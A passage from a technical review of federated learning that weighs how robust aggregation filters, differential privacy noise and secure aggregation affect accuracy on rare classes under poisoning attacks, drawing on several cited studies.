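A filter can help a small class a great deal when an attack is strong. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* simulates fraud detection and clinical risk scoring with 20 institutions. Five of them send updates that are reversed and doubled in length. Under plain averaging, this attack cut the minority class's F1 score from 0.722 to 0.030. The trimmed mean raised it to 0.393, recovering about half of the loss.

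The data were synthetic, and the minority class was hardly rare, at about 30 percent of the data. The trimmed mean removed 30 percent of the values at each end, which left only eight of the 20 values for each parameter. Updates for a class held by one or two institutions would have been much less likely to remain after trimming. The attack was also severe. In a separate test with varying numbers of attackers, plain averaging kept nearly its normal accuracy until attackers made up about 20 percent of the clients. The study therefore supports using the filter only when the share of attackers is above that level.

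Attackers can also target a group directly. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* tests an attacker who wants the model to work well on some data and badly on the rest. The attacker trains such a model, predicts what the honest clients will send, and chooses an update that moves the average to that model. One of the ten clients does this in every round.

On census data, the attack widened the accuracy gap between the favoured and disfavoured groups by 53 points under plain averaging, but changed it by less than 2 points under Krum or the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to preserve accuracy on only two of the ten classes, and overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 17.9 percent, about what a model would score if it recognised only those two. Krum and the trimmed mean kept overall accuracy at 63 to 64 percent, so they preserved much of the model's accuracy on the other eight classes.

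The same paper measured the filters' effect when nobody attacked. On the census data, Krum widened the gap between common and uncommon records by 0.5 points and the trimmed mean by 2 points, which is small compared with the 53 points lost to an attack. But the researchers had split these data evenly at random, so no client was especially unusual. In the OR example, where one client held all the examples of an input, the same two rules lost that input completely. Whether a rare class gains from a filter therefore depends on how its examples are spread over the clients as well as on the number of attackers.

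### How privacy noise changes the balance

Many systems add random noise to updates so that nobody can work out what data produced them. Differential privacy is the usual standard for how much noise is enough. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

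The protected unit may be a single record or a whole client. A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing one unit can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 3$ the limit is 20 times, and $\varepsilon = \infty$ gives no guarantee.

To protect individual records, a client shortens any example's gradient that is longer than $C$ to length $C$, sums the gradients in a batch, and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every direction. A rare class with one example in the batch can contribute at most $C$ in any direction, and a common class with 100 examples can contribute up to $100C$, but the noise is the same for both. The limit also shortens the longest gradients most, and these tend to come from classes the model hasn't learned.

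Noise also affects the filter, making the median less strict towards everyone and less informative. In the ten-client example, the median of the second coordinate is 0, although the correct average is 0.2. If each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the median averages about 0.18, because the noise blurs the boundary between the two groups. The rare class gets most of its weight back, but the result varies by about 0.4 from round to round, twice the size of the signal. Two attackers at $(0,1)$ would shift the median by the same 0.18 on average.

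The banking and healthcare simulation shows the same pattern. Adding noise to the trimmed mean cut the minority class's F1 score under attack by more than two thirds. As the noise increased further, the trimmed mean's advantage over plain averaging shrank, and it nearly vanished below an $\varepsilon$ of about 10. The paper's rough formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 9 for the main run. That formula assumes that each client takes part in one round in 20, but every client took part in every round, so the real privacy guarantee was weaker, and even this weak privacy greatly reduced performance on the minority class.

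Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, studied classes that really are rare. Their model recognises nine types of attack on computer networks. Ten clients trained it, and the server combined their updates with the coordinate-wise median. They divided the detection rate of the worst-detected type by that of the best-detected type. Without poisoning, this ratio was 0.750 with no privacy noise, 0.473 with noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 0.205 with stronger noise at $\varepsilon = 1$.

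The lowest ratio depends on very little data. The rarest type, Worms, had five examples, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the model detected one of them, or 20 percent. Detecting one more would have doubled that rate. Shellcode, with 80 examples, gives firmer evidence that detection of rare types suffered, since the model detected only 52.5 percent of them.

Tory and colleagues conclude that privacy noise was the main cause, and their results support this. The ratio of 0.750 already included the median, so the median alone had not eliminated detection of any type. At $\varepsilon = 1$, detection of the two rare types stayed about the same whether or not some clients were poisoning the model. But the researchers gave every client a similar mix of data, which protects rare types from the worst effects of a median. They also report results for each type only with the median. A run with the same noise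 and plain averaging would show whether noise and filter together do more harm than noise alone.

Some of the apparent harm came from poor tuning. With a fixed learning rate, the F1 score at $\varepsilon = 1$ was 0.007. Adapting the learning rate to the noise raised it to 0.738. Researchers who skipped this step could easily blame the filter or the noise for the loss of rare classes.

Adding small amounts of noise, usually together with clipping, can also defend against poisoning. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* found that on the census data this defence widened the gap between common and uncommon records by 52 points without any attack, and that on CIFAR-10 it did not stop the attack on fairness.

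### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation protects clients without adding noise by showing the server only the combined update. Someone can still infer private information from the finished model, so a system may need noise as well.

Secure aggregation rules out most filters. The server can't compute Krum scores, sort the values for a trimmed mean or estimate a client's class mix. It also can't track which clients a filter rejects. The geometric median and centred clipping remain possible, but the server must then trust clients to shorten or weight their own updates honestly, or require proof that they did.

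Norm clipping works under the same condition. If attackers are as scarce as Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, a system that trains on phones could combine clipping with secure aggregation and need no stricter filter against untargeted attacks. Clipping would still hurt a rare class late in training, when its updates are the longest. The operator could set a high limit, but would have to measure recall for the class on test data to know whether the limit was high enough.

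### A comparison that would settle the matter

To find out whether a rare class gains from a filter, researchers need four runs on the same data, with and without the filter and with and without an attack. Let $R_0$ be the recall of the rare class with neither, $R_F$ with only the filter, $R_A$ with only the attack and $R_{FA}$ with both. If an attack happens with probability $a$, the filter raises expected recall when

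$$a\,(R_{FA} - R_A) > (1-a)\,(R_0 - R_F) .$$

The left side is what the filter saves under attack, and the right side is what it costs otherwise.

The banking and healthcare study has three of the four runs needed to judge whether the filter is worth using, but lacks the one with the filter and no attack. Using F1 scores in place of recall, the filter raised the score by 0.363 under attack. If it would have scored 0.70 without an attack, it lowers the attack-free score by only 0.022, and it is worth using when the chance of an attack exceeds about 6 percent. If it would have scored 0.393, it lowers that score by 0.329, and the chance would have to exceed 48 percent.

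The filter must keep the same $\hat f$ in the runs with and without an attack. Researchers often set $\hat f$ to zero when there are no attackers, as Sun and colleagues did in their main comparison, but an operator would have to know that nobody is attacking to do that. The share of attackers should range from 0.1 percent to the usual 20 percent or more. Repeating all four runs with privacy noise, retuning the learning rate for each, would separate the harm done by the noise from that done by the filter.
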